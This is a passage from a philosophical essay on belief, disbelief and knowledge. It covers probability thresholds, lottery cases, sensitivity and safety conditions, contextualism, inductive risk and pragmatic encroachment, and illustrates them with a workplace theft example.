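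Keefe also argues that the threshold is vague, like the boundary of "tall". This answers the complaint that no reason could favour a threshold of 0.75 over one of 0.749. It also fits the case in which the co-worker's faint memory that Ruth left early lowers the manager's credence to 0.053. This credence narrowly fails to count as disbelief if the threshold is exactly 0.05, but is a borderline case if the threshold is vague, which seems more accurate. Giving up closure is still needed to solve the lottery paradox. Vagueness doesn't help there, because a credence of 0.01 is nowhere near the border, and Keefe doesn't claim that it does.

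Other philosophers keep closure and raise the threshold to 1, so that belief is complete confidence and disbelief is a credence of 0. Nobody who understands the lottery is certain that their own ticket will lose, and Annie isn't certain of most of her claims, so neither paradox arises. But then hardly anyone would believe or disbelieve anything. Keefe is more confident that London is in England than that Bern is in Switzerland, so the second credence must be below 1, yet Keefe surely believes both.

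Dodd defends the certainty view by comparing beliefs to maps. A map that puts Amsterdam east of Paris does not leave open the possibility that Amsterdam is to the west, and Dodd thinks a belief likewise does not leave open the possibility that it is false. Keefe replies that this is true of what the map depicts, but a person can still have some doubt about whether the map is right.

In Clarke's version of the certainty view, people have a credence of 1 in many ordinary claims because they take only some possibilities seriously at a given time. Over lunch, the deskmate could be certain that Ruth is innocent, then stop being certain when someone mentions the note. Keefe objects that even people who aren't thinking about how they could be wrong would think it unfair to bet everything they own against £1 that Strasbourg is in France. Considering more possibilities can also make people more confident.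 Annie is confident enough to print a claim partly because she has thought hard about how it might be false.

Leitgeb's *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014) also preserves closure, but without requiring certainty. The theory requires a credence to be high (above one half, in a common version) and to stay high when the person learns something new that is compatible with their beliefs. All of a person's beliefs follow from a single strongest belief that passes this test, so the conjunction of any two also follows from it.

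The credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, but it is not stable. It would drop to 0.5 if the organizers announced that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. The fifty-key office is similar. After reading the note, the manager has a credence of about 0.03 that Ruth is the thief and about 0.02 for each of the others. If the manager then learned that the thief was either Ruth or her colleague Omar, the credence that Ruth is innocent would fall from 0.97 to 0.40.

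Suppose there are again ten keyholders, but instead of the note the manager has the door records that place Ruth outside the building. The manager's credence that Ruth is guilty is then 0.011, and that Omar is guilty, 0.11. If the manager learned that it was one of the two, he or she would still be 91% confident that Ruth is innocent. So on Leitgeb's theory the manager can disbelieve the accusation because of the door records, but not merely because many people had keys. This result is attractive because, although the credences in Ruth's innocence are close (0.97 and 0.99), only the door records give the manager a reason to think her less likely to be guilty than the others.

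But the theory makes belief depend on how a person divides up the possibilities. Someone who considers only whether ticket 1 will win, without distinguishing the other 99 tickets, can believe that it will lose. If Annie treats every combination of true and false claims in her book as a separate possibility, the most she can believe about the 300 claims is that at least one is true. She can avoid this by asking a coarser question, such as roughly how many errors the book contains, but then she no longer has a belief about each claim. Giving up closure seems the better choice for Annie, though Leitgeb's theory does better for the fifty keyholders.

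### Suspending judgment at a very low credence

A probability threshold can also require disbelief where suspending judgment seems reasonable. On a threshold of 0.05, someone with one ticket in a 100-ticket lottery should disbelieve that it will win, yet it seems reasonable for them to have no opinion until the draw.

Friedman's "Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief" (2013) generalizes the point. As Del Rio (2022) reconstructs it in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, the argument starts from the principle that people may suspend judgment on an ordinary claim when they have no evidence for or against it. For example, a person with no evidence about a table's length may suspend judgment on whether it is exactly 2 metres long. The table could have any of infinitely many exact lengths, more than even an infinite list could contain. The person's credences in these lengths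 can't add up to more than 1, so most of them must be exactly 0. A person may therefore suspend judgment on some claims in which their credence must be 0. If that is right, no range of credences can define suspended judgment, not even the whole range between 0 and 1.

Del Rio finds two faults in this. The principle about suspending judgment concerns what a person's *evidence* permits, and no evidence requires a credence of 0 in the claim that the table is exactly 2 metres long. The person has to give 0 to most possible lengths, but which ones depends on the credences they give the others. The evidence would also permit a small positive credence in 2 metres, and a person with that credence could suspend judgment without conflict.

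The other fault is that "no evidence" can mean two things. Philo has a mystery ticket and doesn't know what it is for, or even whether it is a lottery ticket. Sophie knows that hers is one of an uncountable infinity of lottery tickets, only one of which will win. Philo can obviously suspend judgment, and he doesn't have to have a credence of 0 that his ticket will win. Sophie does have to have a credence of 0 that hers will. It isn't obvious that she may still suspend judgment, because she would be withholding an opinion on something she couldn't be more confident about.

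Del Rio's replies seem to work against the infinite version of the argument, but a finite version is still a problem for anyone with a disbelief threshold of 0.05. Suppose the table's length, to the nearest millimetre, is one of 1,000 possibilities. At most 19 of them can have a credence above 0.05, so a person who has never seen the table would have to disbelieve at least 981 claims about its length. Sophie's difficulty doesn't arise, because this person isn't certain that any of the claims is false. Del Rio grants that it is intuitive to allow suspended judgment in ordinary lotteries, and agrees with Friedman that no plausible account identifies suspended judgment with a precise credence.

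One alternative is to represent confidence as a range instead of a precise number. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon asks whether there is a foul-smelling vinegar factory in Slough. Most people have no idea, and it would be strange for them to settle on a credence of 0.37. Sturgeon says that their confidence covers a range, and that they suspend judgment when the range is wide enough. Friedman (2022), in *committed neutrality in the rational mind*, works out that the width of the range must exceed both its lower end and the distance from its upper end to 1, so a range from 0.1 to 0.9 qualifies but one from 0.4 to 0.6 doesn't.

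Sturgeon's account works well for the Slough example but badly for lotteries. People who know the odds have precise credences, so on this account they can't be agnostic about whether their ticket will win, however many tickets there are, or about how a fair coin will land. Friedman concludes that the account leaves out an important range of cases, and the coin example makes it hard to disagree.

A threshold theorist can at least allow for the coin. Dorst adds that suspending judgment may well differ from not having a belief, but that the difference can't affect accuracy. Neither state becomes more accurate if the claim turns out to be true, so if their scores differed, one would always be the better choice. This argument supports treating the two alike in the derivation, but it doesn't explain how anyone could suspend judgment at a probability of 0.01.

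The best available explanation is probably that the threshold moves with how bad an error would be. If a false belief is more than 99 times as bad as a true one is good, a person should suspend judgment on a claim with a credence of 0.01. For any credence above 0, a person should suspend judgment if error is bad enough. This explains every finite case and leaves only credences of 0 and 1, where del Rio's replies apply. Rosa's *Rational requirements for suspended judgment* offers the more cautious option of accepting only those requirements on agnostics that follow from both the Lockean approach and a rival approach based on the logic of belief.

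If the threshold for disbelief moves, a person's credence alone doesn't settle whether they should disbelieve a claim. In the office with fifty keyholders and no note, a bookkeeper who suspends judgment on Ruth at 0.02 must regard a false belief as more than 49 times as bad as a true one is good. Few agnostics are likely to have such a ratio in mind. The bookkeeper is more likely to be thinking that none of the evidence is about Ruth in particular, which is also a common reason for denying that lottery ticket holders know their tickets will lose. A threshold on credence doesn't distinguish a 0.02 based on counting keys from a 0.02 based on checking where Ruth was.

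## What knowing a claim false requires beyond high probability

Most people would be inclined to say that the manager knows Ruth didn't take the money after checking where she was that day, but not after only counting fifty keys. Philosophers have studied this difference mainly through examples about lotteries.

Suppose someone holds one ticket in a fair lottery of a million and believes, purely because of the odds, that it will lose. The belief has a 99.9999% chance of being true. But as Smith observes in *What Else Justification Could Be*, it doesn't seem to be knowledge, even if the ticket does lose. Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, thinks that no odds would be long enough for the holder to know this, since the ticket might still win. Yet people who read in a reliable newspaper that another ticket won do seem to know that they lost, even though newspapers surely print a wrong number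 more often than once in a million.

This comparison is flawed because people who read the newspaper still know the odds. Priest (2022), in *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability*, points out that the report adds to the evidence they already had, so reading it doesn't make an error more likely. In a better example from Smith, Bob has one of 100 tickets in a community lottery and one of a million in a national lottery. Both draws have taken place. Bob watched the community draw on television and heard the announcer read out someone else's number, but he hasn't seen the national result. He seems to know that he lost the community lottery but not that he lost the national one.

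Bob started with a 1 in 100 chance of winning the community lottery. If he won, the announcer must have misread the winning number. Suppose announcers do that once in a thousand draws. Then the chance that Bob won is now about 1 in 100,000, ten times his chance in the national lottery. So he knows he didn't win the community lottery but doesn't know he didn't win the national one, although he should have a lower credence that he won the national one.

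### Would the belief have been different?

In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from a 1981 book, Nozick (1988) proposes that people know something only if they wouldn't believe it if it weren't true. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. This condition implies that a person knows a claim is false only if they wouldn't have believed it false had it been true.

This fits Bob's two tickets. If he had won the community lottery, he would have heard his own number, but if he had won the national lottery, he would still believe that he had lost. The two grounds for clearing Ruth differ in the same way, because the door records would have looked different if she had been in the building, but there would have been fifty keys whoever took the money.

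Nozick asks what would happen if the claim were true, not what would happen in every situation one can imagine, so his condition doesn't demand certainty. If Bob had won, the announcer would almost certainly have read his number correctly, so it doesn't matter that a hoax broadcast is possible.

Nozick adds that someone who knows a claim would still believe it if circumstances were slightly different and the claim were still true. In an example from Gilbert Harman, newspapers report a dictator's death, then falsely retract the story. One reader misses the retraction and still believes the dictator is dead. Nozick denies that this reader knows it, because seeing the retraction would have changed the reader's mind.

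Requiring sensitivity seems to rule out too much. Suppose Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a chute that is well maintained and has never failed. A few moments later, he seems to know that the bag is no longer upstairs. But he would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down, so his belief is not sensitive.

Some defenders of sensitivity reply that if the bag were still upstairs, that might be because Ernie had been busy and never dropped it, in which case he wouldn't think it was in the basement. This reply can't help with the claim that the bag is stuck in the chute, which could be true only if someone had dropped it. Zhao's *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in the Sensitivity Subjunctives* raises a more general objection, starting from one of Nozick's own cases. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and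 tell her he was well, so she would still believe it. Yet she seems to know that he is well, and Nozick allows for this by asking only what she would believe using the same method, looking at him. But Ernie's method includes seeing the bag go down the chute, so if the method must stay the same, situations in which he never dropped the bag don't count.

The alternative is to let a belief pass whenever the person would have used a different method had it been false. Zhao shows that this is too lenient. Suppose the grandmother's eyesight is so bad that she can't tell a sick person from a healthy one. If her grandson were ill, she would rely on the family's word instead of her eyes, so her belief that he is well passes, though she is right only by luck. Sensitivity seems to capture something valuable about the television broadcast and the door records, but it is doubtful that all knowledge is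 sensitive.

### Could the person easily have been wrong?

According to Oxford Bibliographies, the most common response to such problems was to replace sensitivity with safety. A belief is safe if the person couldn't easily have been wrong. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, compares several versions of this condition. On Ernest Sosa's, the person would not easily have held the belief without its being true. On Duncan Pritchard's, the belief is true in nearly all, if not all, nearby possible worlds in which the person forms it in the same way. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and a nearby one differs little from the actual world. Timothy Williamson also says that people who know couldn't easily have been wrong in a similar case, but he uses judgments about knowledge to decide which cases are similar enough, so Bogardus sets his version aside as circular.

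Pritchard uses safety to explain the lottery case. A ticket is very unlikely to win, but only a few numbered balls would have to fall differently for it to do so. The holder who believes it will lose could therefore easily have been wrong, where "easily" doesn't depend on probability. A reliable newspaper has checks against misprints, so Pritchard thinks more would have to be different for it to print the wrong result. Ernie's belief is also safe if the bag would snag only after a large enough change in what actually happened.

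That condition may not hold. Ochoa (2025) notes in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination* that a lottery belief is true in the great majority of nearby worlds, so safety can exclude it only by forbidding even one nearby world in which the belief is false. A typing error and a bag catching on a bolt are also small changes, so they too may happen in nearby worlds. Priest mentions a couple whose newspaper wrongly printed the six numbers on their ticket as the winning numbers in a $4.3 million draw. *Safety, Skepticism, and Lotteries* (2012) argues that any version of safety strict enough to explain the lottery leads to scepticism, and *Inductive knowledge and lotteries* (2021) argues that Pritchard's attempt to avoid this problem fails.

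Other critics look for knowledge that isn't safe. In Juan Comesaña's example, Judy stands at a crossroads and directs guests to a party down the left road. If she sees Michael, she will tell him the same thing and then have the party moved. One guest nearly comes disguised as Michael, decides against it, and gets correct directions. The guest seems to know where the party is, despite nearly being misled. Bogardus replies that the danger was over before the guest asked. Similarly, someone who finds a gas mask just before the gas arrives is safe when they breathe in, even though they narrowly escaped.

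Bogardus's own case avoids this reply. An employee who always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25 reads the time, 8:22, from an extremely accurate clock. Unknown to her, a radioactive isotope beside the clock could decay at any moment, which would freeze the clock at 8:22. It hasn't decayed yet, so the clock is working and, Bogardus says, she knows the time. But she could easily have arrived at 8:24 and read 8:22 from a frozen clock. A defender of safety could insist that she is merely lucky, like someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment. It is hard to be confident whether she knows the time or is just lucky.

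Ochoa's counterexample is stronger because it concerns the lottery itself. In an intergalactic lottery, each of an astronomical number of planets spends nearly five thousand years choosing one digit of the winning number. One planet waits for fungus to grow into the shape of a digit on platforms of 16,000 square kilometres. A ticket that differs from the winning number in every digit could have won only if history had gone differently on every planet. The ticket's holder couldn't easily have been wrong about losing, but still has only the odds to go on, and doesn't seem to know that the ticket lost.

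If these other histories count as nearby, so would much smaller changes, such as someone swapping the ticket in the holder's drawer for a copy. The holder would then no longer know where the ticket is. This makes it doubtful that ticket holders fail to know because they could easily be wrong.

### Would an error need explaining?

Smith answers that some errors need explaining and others don't. If Bob won the community lottery after all, something must have gone wrong, such as the announcer misreading the result. If he won the national lottery, nothing needs to have gone wrong, because some ticket had to win. Similarly, if Ruth took the money even though the door records place her elsewhere, there must be an explanation, perhaps a faulty card reader. But if she took it even though forty-nine other people had keys, there need not be one.

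Smith calls the relation between the broadcast and Bob's belief normic support. Evidence normically supports a conclusion if, among the worlds where the evidence is true, the most normal ones where the conclusion is false are less normal than the most normal ones where it is true. An outcome can be normal in this sense without being frequent. Tim may normally get home by six even if roadworks have delayed him every day this month, because the roadworks explain each late arrival as an exception.

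Normic support is a condition on justified belief, not directly on knowledge. Smith thinks a justified belief is a good candidate for knowledge because it will be knowledge if the facts are favourable. If Bob won the community lottery but the announcer misread his number, he doesn't know that he lost, but he is still reasonable to think so. Sensitivity can't explain why, since his belief is no longer sensitive. Someone who relies on the odds wouldn't know that they had lost, however favourable the facts were. Smith argues in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified* that such a person isn't even justified in believing it. If so, a disbelief threshold of 0.05 is too weak a standard even for justified belief.

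The theory also allows people to combine their beliefs, because a conjunction has as much normic support as its least supported part, however many parts there are. So if door records clear nine of the ten keyholders, the manager may conclude that the tenth did it, without adding up nine small chances of error.

But this has a strange result. Smith holds that a healthy person's sudden death from a heart attack would need a special explanation, so we can justifiably believe that a given healthy person won't soon die of one. Combining such beliefs about everyone in a city of a million healthy people would justify believing that none of them will. If each person's risk in the coming month were 1 in 100,000, about ten would probably die, and the chance of no deaths would be about 1 in 22,000. Smith doesn't think this result is clearly disastrous, but cites it as a reason to stay neutral on whether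 justified beliefs can always be combined.

The normic theory that Smith defends also rules out some disbelief that looks harmless. If someone is about to toss 100 fair coins, the probability that they will all land heads is less than 1 in $10^{30}$. But all heads is just one of the possible sequences, and none needs more explanation than another, so the theory permits us to believe only that all heads is extremely unlikely, not that it won't happen. This may be the right standard for knowledge, but it is a demanding one for belief.

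### Zebras and painted mules

If a person can know a claim is false despite some risk of error, then some of the ways the claim could be true must not matter. In Fred Dretske's best-known example, which Vogel quotes in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?*, a visitor to a zoo sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". Suppose the claim is that one of them is a mule. The visitor can see that none of them is an ordinary mule, but a mule that the zoo had painted with stripes would look exactly like these animals.

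Dretske thinks the zoo visitor knows that the animal is a zebra but doesn't know that it isn't a painted mule. On this kind of view, a person who knows something needs to have excluded only the *relevant* alternatives. Stine (1976) agrees that the visitor needn't have looked for evidence of paint, because a disguised mule isn't a possibility worth considering in a respectable zoo.

Dretske's verdict that a visitor can know an animal is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a painted mule conflicts with closure for knowledge, which many philosophers accept. Alspector-Kelly defines closure in *Epistemic Closure* as the principle that people who know one thing, and believe another because it follows, know the second thing too. If the animal is a zebra, it follows that it isn't a painted mule. Nozick's condition conflicts with closure in the same way, since a visitor looking at a painted mule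 would still believe that it wasn't one.

Vogel replies that the visitor does have evidence against the painted mule. Zoos generally exhibit real animals, and disguising a mule would be a lot of trouble. To show that this background knowledge matters, Vogel imagines a driver who sees a striped, horse-like animal by a road through ranchland in the American West. The animal looks just as much like a zebra as the one in the zoo, but it is far from clear that the driver knows it is a zebra.

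Vogel's reply is persuasive about zoos, but it works less well where the background knowledge is mostly statistical. In another of Vogel's examples, someone parked a car on a city street a few hours ago and seems to know where it is. But thieves steal hundreds of cars a day in large cities, and many people would say the owner doesn't know that this one is still there.

Whether a possibility is relevant can also depend on facts the person is unaware of. Nozick discusses Henry, who sees a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché copies. Henry doesn't know that it is a barn, because if it weren't, it might well be a copy. If all the copies were in another country, he might know. Similarly, a guard who reads the door records can know that Ruth was outside without testing whether somebody copied her card. But if copied cards are circulating in the office, the guard has to rule out that possibility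 too, even if unaware of the copies.

### Does "know" change its meaning?

Lewis turns these ideas into a definition. People know something if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that we, the people discussing their knowledge, are properly ignoring. Two of his rules for what we may ignore are that we may never ignore what is actually the case, and that if two possibilities are saliently alike, we must ignore both or neither. Some ticket will win, and each ticket's winning is like every other's, so nobody may ignore the possibility that theirs will win. Under the same rules, the manager cannot clear all fifty keyholders. But we may usually assume that perception, memory and testimony are working properly, which is why a newspaper can provide knowledge.

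Lewis's most disputed rule is that we are not ignoring a possibility if we are paying attention to it. At lunch, the staff may truly say that the guard knows Ruth was outside. If a lawyer then brings up faulty card readers, and the records can't exclude them, "the guard knows" becomes false in that conversation, even though the guard's evidence hasn't changed. This makes Lewis a contextualist, someone who thinks that what it takes for "knows" to apply varies with the conversation. Keith DeRose, another contextualist, thinks that asserting or denying that someone knows a claim tends to raise the standard until only a sensitive belief meets it.

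Critics object that contextualism changes the subject, because the guard wanted to find out whether Ruth was definitely outside and instead learned something about the word "know". *Possibilities Regained* (Piazza and Dolcini, 2020) makes this complaint easy to understand by explicitly restating Lewis's definition as an account of when a person satisfies "knows" in a given context.

Contextualists can reply that people often need to know what a word requires before they can answer a question that uses it. Lewis borrows a comparison with "flat", which applies to a surface with no bumps except those we are properly ignoring. Once it is clear which bumps matter, we can say whether a table is flat. But the comparison with context-dependent words is imperfect, because someone who said "it's evening" yesterday doesn't take it back this morning, whereas a guard who hears about the faulty readers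 may well say "I thought I knew, but I didn't."

Lewis admits that some people will deny that merely mentioning a possibility makes it relevant, and he calls the result a standoff. The staff can avoid this dispute by asking the guard which ways into the building the records rule out, since the answer is the same at lunch and in front of the lawyer.

### The gatecrashers

The philosopher L. J. Cohen devised a legal case with the same structure as the lottery. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether one particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501. If a civil court needs only to find it more likely than not that he didn't pay, the organizers should win a suit against him. By the same reasoning, they should win against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

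The problem remains even when the crowd is more lopsided. If only ten people had paid, the credence that this man was one of them would be 0.01, well below the illustrative threshold for disbelief, but many people would still object to a verdict against him based on the head count alone. In the original case, suppose a witness says she saw him climb the fence, and she is right nine times out of ten, both when people climb and when they don't. The credence that he paid is then about 0.10. Most people would rather rely on the witness, even though the risk of error is ten times as high.

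The proposed conditions on knowledge all help describe the difference. If the man had paid, the head count would be the same, but the witness would probably have said something else. Her mistake would also need an explanation, whereas his being one of the ten who paid would not. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, calls this the problem of merely statistical evidence and counts it among the leading objections to probability thresholds for belief. Giving up the rule that beliefs can be combined helps with the lottery paradox but not here, because this case concerns a single belief about a single person.

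### The case for settling for credence

One response is that people need only calibrated credences, so it is a mistake to look for an extra condition. A person's credences are calibrated if about 1 in 100 of the claims they give a credence of 0.01 turn out to be true, about 1 in 10 of those they give 0.10, and so on. If calibration is the aim, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer a belief that is wrong once in 100,000 times to one that is wrong once in a million. The more frequent errors are still errors, even if, as Smith can say, they have explanations.

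Some of the intuitions about lotteries also have simpler explanations. Smith says Bob could reasonably throw away his community ticket but not his national one. Suppose the prizes are £1,000 and £1 million. At the probabilities above, the community ticket is worth about a penny and the national ticket about £1, so Bob should take more care of the national ticket whether or not he knows that either has lost. If the prizes were equal, the community ticket would be worth more, and it would be a mistake to throw it away and keep the national one. Priest thinks people deny knowing they have lost partly because the possibility of winning is so salient, and partly because saying "I know I lost" suggests that they can rule it out.

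McGlynn, in *Justification as 'Would-Be' Knowledge*, argues against Smith that a belief is justified when it is sufficiently likely to be true, including in lotteries. Shearer, in *An Unfortunate Outcome of Banning Statistical Support for Belief*, adds that refusing to count statistics would undermine many everyday beliefs. If Mary said she was driving to New York for the weekend, her friends will believe on Saturday that she is there. This commits them to disbelieving that a truck hit her on the way, and their only evidence against such an accident is its rarity. Smith could reply that an accident would need a special explanation, but the friends still seem to dismiss it because it is rare. Even Lewis remarks that how strongly to believe in the defendant's guilt and how to vote matter more to jurors than whether they can truly say that they know.

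One weakness of calibration is that a person can achieve it without learning anything. Exactly one of the fifty keyholders is the thief, so a manager who gives each of them a 0.02 credence of being the thief is perfectly calibrated but has no idea who it is. Nobody would be satisfied with this if they could look at the door records.

The manager can express this difference with credences by also reporting the likelihood ratio of the evidence. There would be fifty keys whether or not Ruth took the money, so the number of keys has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence about her in particular. The door records had a ratio of 0.1. The ratio measures roughly what sensitivity was meant to capture, but it comes in degrees and doesn't require anyone to decide which possible worlds are nearby. If the manager said, "My credence is 0.02, and I have no evidence about Ruth herself," the staff would learn most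 of what they wanted to find out by asking whether the manager knows.

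## How the cost of error sets the standard

The manager may have only a credence and a likelihood ratio to report, but still has to decide what to do about Ruth. That decision depends partly on how bad each possible mistake would be.

Suppose a person has to treat a claim either as true or as false. Let $L$ be the loss from treating a true claim as false, and $M$ the loss from treating a false claim as true, with no loss for getting it right. Someone with credence $c$ in the claim can expect to lose $cL$ by treating it as false and $(1-c)M$ by treating it as true. Treating it as false is better when the first amount is smaller:

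$$cL < (1-c)M, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad c < \frac{M}{L+M}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.50. If treating a true claim as false is 99 times as bad as the opposite mistake, the cut-off is 0.01. The formula has the same form as the threshold for disbelief based on the value of accuracy, but $L$ and $M$ can include money, injuries and anything else that matters to the person deciding.

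After reading the note, the manager has a credence of 0.14 that Ruth took the money. Changing the code on the cash box without telling her would cause a little awkwardness if she is innocent, but leaving it alone would invite another theft if she is guilty. If the theft would be 19 times as bad as the awkwardness, the manager should change the code at any credence above 0.05, so 0.14 is enough. The same evidence may be too weak to justify dismissing her. If dismissing an innocent employee would be nine times as bad as keeping a thief, the manager should keep Ruth on unless the credence rises above 0.90.

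The door records lower the credence to about 0.016, which is low enough to treat the accusation as false in both decisions. But it would be too high if the manager were deciding whether to give Ruth the combination to a safe, and trusting a thief with it would be 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing her. Real decisions often allow a third option, such as looking for more evidence first.

### Should scientists weigh the cost of error?

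Losses clearly matter to the manager's decisions, but it is more controversial whether they should matter to a scientist who is only trying to find out what is true. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that they must. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. Rudner thinks this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists required that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

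Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose tests on a sample leave a probability of 0.03 that the batch is contaminated. If the doctor thinks using a contaminated batch would be 99 times as bad as wasting a good one, the highest acceptable probability of contamination is 0.01, so the children shouldn't get the vaccine. If the vet thinks it would be 9 times as bad, the limit is 0.10, so the monkeys should get it.

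Declaring the batch clean would therefore mislead the doctor, and declaring it contaminated would mislead the vet. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for everyone who doesn't need it. The problem is worse for a law of physics, which bears on so many decisions that there is no single loss from being wrong about it. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should report probabilities and let other people combine these with their own potential losses.

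Rudner had anticipated this proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.03 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.03. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he admits that the objection is weighty. He also admits that textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are. Rudner's objection seems hasty as a point about confidence, since people can be 97% confident of something without first accepting a claim about how confident they are, but a scientist who publishes a probability does have to settle on a figure.

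Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, has a better answer to Jeffrey. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas points out that scientists take similar risks much earlier, when they choose a method, decide which data to trust and interpret the results. The probability they report therefore already depends on risks that the doctor and the vet don't know about.

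Douglas illustrates this with experiments on whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any exposure, so researchers have to choose how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals will count as an effect. A stricter standard makes them less likely to report an effect that isn't real, but more likely to miss one that is. To reduce both kinds of error, they need a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

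Jeffrey could reply that the researchers should publish the number of tumours in each group and let readers set their own standard. That would help, but it is much harder to publish every judgment about which observations to trust. Suppose the guard copies the door records by hand, finds a smudged entry that could show Ruth leaving at either 5:10 or 6:10, and writes down 5:10. The manager who reads the copy can't allow for the risk that the guard chose the wrong time. If a mistake could get Ruth fired, the guard should have considered that before choosing, or at least mentioned the smudge.

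Neither Douglas nor Hempel thinks that the cost of an error is evidence. The harm a contaminated vaccine would do does not make contamination more likely. Douglas argues that the cost affects how much risk of error to accept at each stage, including the stages that produce the evidence. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument fails, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. This seems right, since advisers know roughly which decisions will depend on their reports.

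### Believing a claim and accepting it

The doctor's credence that the vaccine is contaminated is 0.03, which counts as disbelief on the illustrative threshold of 0.05. But the doctor should still act as if the vaccine is contaminated. Some philosophers describe such cases by distinguishing believing a claim from accepting it, or acting as if it were true. In their terms, a doctor who does so accepts that the vaccine is contaminated without believing it.

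Jeffrey finds a more extreme example in Plato's *Meno*. Meno argues that people can't inquire into something they don't already know, because they wouldn't recognize the answer if they found it. Socrates tries to refute this, then adds that people will be better and braver if they believe they ought to inquire. Jeffrey reads this last remark as an argument about expected value. If knowledge has a value of 1,000 and wasted effort has a value of −1, inquiry is worth trying even if the chance that it can produce knowledge is only 0.001. Someone with that credence should inquire despite being nearly certain that inquiry is useless.

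A person can choose to accept a claim for one purpose and not for another, as the manager does by changing the code and keeping Ruth on. Nobody can choose beliefs in this way, so the manager can't believe that Ruth is guilty while standing at the cash box and stop believing it in the personnel office. A reward can also be a good reason to accept a claim without being a reason to think it true. An offer of £1,000 to act as if Ruth were guilty might give her deskmate a reason to do so, but it wouldn't be evidence about the theft.

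This suggests that evidence determines how confident to be, and that confidence and losses together determine what to do. On this view, a person who treats an accusation as false because acting on it would do too much harm hasn't judged it false. But some philosophers think that practical losses also affect what a person *knows*.

### The bank cases

The best-known argument for this view starts from two stories by DeRose. In one, DeRose and his wife plan to deposit their paychecks on a Friday afternoon, but the lines at the bank are long. He suggests coming back the next day. She says lots of banks close on Saturdays, and he replies that he knows this one will be open, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the other, he has the same memory and is just as confident, but the couple have written a large check that will bounce unless they deposit their pay before Monday. When she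 asks whether he knows the bank will be open, he says he doesn't and had better go in and make sure.

Both replies sound right, although his evidence is the same in both cases. DeRose, a contextualist, thinks the standard for using the word "know" rises when more is at stake. Jason Stanley, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath think instead that the stakes affect whether he knows. Philosophers call their view *pragmatic encroachment* because practical matters encroach on what seemed to be a question about evidence.

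Fantl and McGrath, in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, give an argument that doesn't depend on how the stories sound. Suppose people can know things without being certain of them, and that when little is at stake, DeRose knows the bank will be open. If stakes don't affect knowledge, he also knows this when a lot is at stake. He also knows that waiting until Saturday will turn out best if the bank will be open. So he knows that waiting will turn out best, and someone who knows which option will turn out best is surely justified in taking it. But he isn't justified in waiting, because he could be wrong and the result would be disastrous. So when the stakes are high, he doesn't know that the bank will be open.

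The step most open to doubt is the one from knowing that an option will turn out best to being justified in taking it. The rule with $L$ and $M$ doesn't support that step, since under it people must take account of every chance of error, even about things they know. Fantl and McGrath defend the step by looking at how people reason. Someone deciding whether to eat ice cream may weigh its taste against its effect on their health. But nobody at the edge of a frozen pond weighs the fact that the ice will hold them against the risk that it won't. They may go back and forth between the two thoughts, but they don't weigh one against the other. Fantl and McGrath conclude that people who have "the ice will hold" as a reason can't also have the risk that it won't as a reason on the other side.

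This observation has another possible explanation. Saying flatly that the ice will hold suggests that the speaker has finished thinking about whether it will, so it is odd to mention the risk immediately afterwards. In *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, McGrath considers replies that keep a link between knowledge and reasons for action without letting stakes change what a person knows. One is that other considerations can defeat a reason even when the person knows it to be true.

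Pragmatic encroachment also has consequences that Fantl and McGrath admit are hard to accept. A person who has checked the bank's hours more carefully may not know that it will be open, while someone less well informed does, because the careful person has more to lose. Stanley avoids saying that two people with the same evidence can differ in what they know. On his account, a person's evidence consists of what they know, so rising stakes can take away evidence as well as knowledge, and can lower the probability of a claim. Fantl and McGrath find this harder to accept than the consequence it was meant to avoid, because being offered a large bet that a die will land on 6 doesn't make a 6 less probable.

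If pragmatic encroachment is true, the manager with the door records might know that Ruth didn't take the money if the decision is whether to change the code, but not if it is whether to give her the safe combination. Anyone told that the manager "knows the accusation is false" would then have to ask what the manager stood to lose to tell how strong the evidence was.

### Testing the bank cases

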